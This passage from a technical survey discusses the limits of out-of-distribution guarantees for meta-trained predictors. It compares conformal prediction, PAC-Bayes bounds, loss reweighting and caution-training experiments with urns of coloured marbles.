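The 1-bit argument compares two predictors on the same data, but in decision problems an action changes what happens next, so a small regret in prediction may not prevent a harmful action. Suppose a network controls a chemical plant, with a proven safety rule as its fallback. If the network's first action ruins the reactor, moving all the weight to the safety rule afterwards doesn't repair it. The program also cannot score the rule properly, because it never sees what would have happened if the rule had been in control.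 A bound on regret in decision problems therefore needs further assumptions, for example that the program can recover from any single mistake.

### What other remedies assume

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* uses a counting argument to show that past tasks alone cannot guarantee good performance on the next one. If each task could be any function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs, the tasks seen so far have the same number of possible continuations for every possible next task. Any guarantee for new tasks must therefore either rest on an assumption about how they relate to the old ones or be relative, like the mixture's.

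| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Does it hold out-of-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing or switching with PTW | Loss close to the better predictor's on every sequence | Log loss | Yes, but only relative to PTW |
| Controlling each category's error | Low average regret in each category | The category appears in training | For rare categories, not for missing ones |
| Penalising large losses more | A smaller penalty for rare tasks | The task appears in training | For rare tasks, not for missing ones |
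| Conformal prediction sets | Sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate | Exchangeable cases | No, in the standard version |
| PAC-Bayes bounds | A limit on average loss | New tasks from the training prior | No |
| Training for caution | Nothing proved | Unfamiliar inputs make the networks disagree | Sometimes, in experiments |

### Changing the training objective

Li and Teng propose two changes to training that would reduce the η/w term in their bound for rare tasks, but they test neither.

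The first change requires a category label for each training task, but users don't have to supply labels after training. The developer measures the network's gap separately for each category and trains to reduce the largest one. If the gap for category j is η_j, the network's average log loss in that category is exactly η_j higher than the best predictor's, however rare the category is.

These gaps cannot all be close to zero if the network needs time to identify the category. With 1,000 categories, an equal mixture of their best predictors has a gap of at most 10 bits in each. That is far below the limit of almost 16,000 bits for a family that makes up one millionth of training when the overall gap is 0.01 bits. But the guarantee is an average over the category, so the network can still fail on a rare task within it. To compute the gaps, the developer has to know or estimate the lowest possible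 loss for each category.

The second change needs no labels. Instead of the average loss on a sequence, training minimises the average of the loss raised to a power p of at least 2, which penalises large losses more heavily. The bound on squared error for a task of weight w is then of the order of

log₂(1/w) + log₂(n + 1) + (η/w)^(1/p).

With p = 2, the last term falls from 10,486 to 102 for w = 2⁻²⁰ and η = 0.01. This comparison is too favourable, because η now measures excess squared loss, which is much harder to keep small. If the loss on a typical sequence is 185 bits, a network whose ordinary log loss is within 0.01 bits of the new optimum's would have an excess squared loss of at least 3.7, and the last term would be about 2,000. The new optimum also differs from the Bayesian mixture, so average log loss on familiar data may get slightly worse.

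### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal methods turn a network's forecasts into sets of possible answers. In the standard version, the developer:

1. Collects 99 cases with known answers, each from a separate task the network did not train on.
2. Scores each case by 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer.
3. Takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold.
4. Gives, for a new case, the set of all answers whose score would not exceed the threshold.

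If the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank. The set therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the right answer, even if the network is poor. That chance is an average over tasks, so the sets could miss the right answer every time for a task that makes up 5 per cent of cases.

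The guarantee no longer holds if the new case comes from a different distribution. For example, with the exact mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins and a target of 75 per cent, after many tosses the set contains only the face that has come up more often. That face is right 80 per cent of the time on the training coins but only half the time on a fair coin.

A variant called adaptive conformal inference does work on changed data. It widens the prediction sets after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. With a target of 10 per cent misses and a step size of 0.01, the share of misses over 10,000 cases is within 1 percentage point of the target for any sequence of data. The method needs the right answer after each forecast, and it controls only the long-run average, which it could achieve by sometimes listing every possible answer and sometimes none.

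### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound limits how much worse a network does on new tasks than on its training tasks. It applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. The developer compares Q with a reference distribution P, chosen before seeing the data. For n independent training tasks, with one sequence from each, and losses between 0 and 1, the average loss on new tasks exceeds the average training loss by at most

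√((D_KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The divergence here is in natural logarithms.

With a million tasks, a divergence of 10,000 and 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.07. That is useful for an error rate but much less so for log loss. If a floor on the probabilities caps the loss at 2,807 bits per sequence, 7 per cent of the range is about 200 bits, while the KT estimator's regret bound is 5 bits.

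The bound covers tasks the network did not train on, provided they come from the same prior as the training tasks. It limits only the average over that prior, so it does not guarantee performance on any particular rare task. When a learner also adjusts its weights to each new task, similar bounds include a second term that depends on the number of examples per task.

### Training for caution

For decisions, a developer can instead try to make a network avoid unfamiliar options. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. Ordinary meta-training leads to agents that treat both in the same way. Their method adds a second stage of training:

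1. Train several networks separately on the same familiar tasks. They should agree on these tasks but often disagree on unfamiliar ones.
2. Train another network, the meta-policy, to choose actions using the first networks' estimates of each action's value. Its training includes some tasks that are unfamiliar to the first networks.

In one experiment, an agent chose between two urns of ten marbles and received a reward of 1 if the marble drawn was green, 0 if it was white and −1 if it was red. The 20 networks in the first stage trained only with these colours, while the meta-policy also trained with blue marbles. In testing, one urn held only white marbles and the other could contain yellow ones, which no network had encountered in training.

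If blue marbles had been worth −1 in training, the agent chose the white urn more often as the number of yellow marbles rose. If blue had been worth 1 or 2, it chose the white urn less often as that number rose. Each result covered five trained agents and all 66 possible mixes of marbles. In a grid world with new grey marbles, agents with bad experiences of unfamiliar colours also avoided most of the grey marbles, but they collected slightly fewer of the valuable green ones.

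The meta-policy therefore learns caution from earlier unfamiliar cases, and that caution can be wrong for the next one. The method also fails if all the first networks agree on a wrong answer. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that a meta-policy that sees the situation directly may learn to ignore the disagreement signal, leaving it with no useful response to a truly new situation.

A later alarm for tabular networks, from Nguyen and colleagues, also relies on disagreement and has similar limits. It cannot perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. It could trigger a fallback, such as asking a person, but that helps only if the alarm sounds before an irreversible action.
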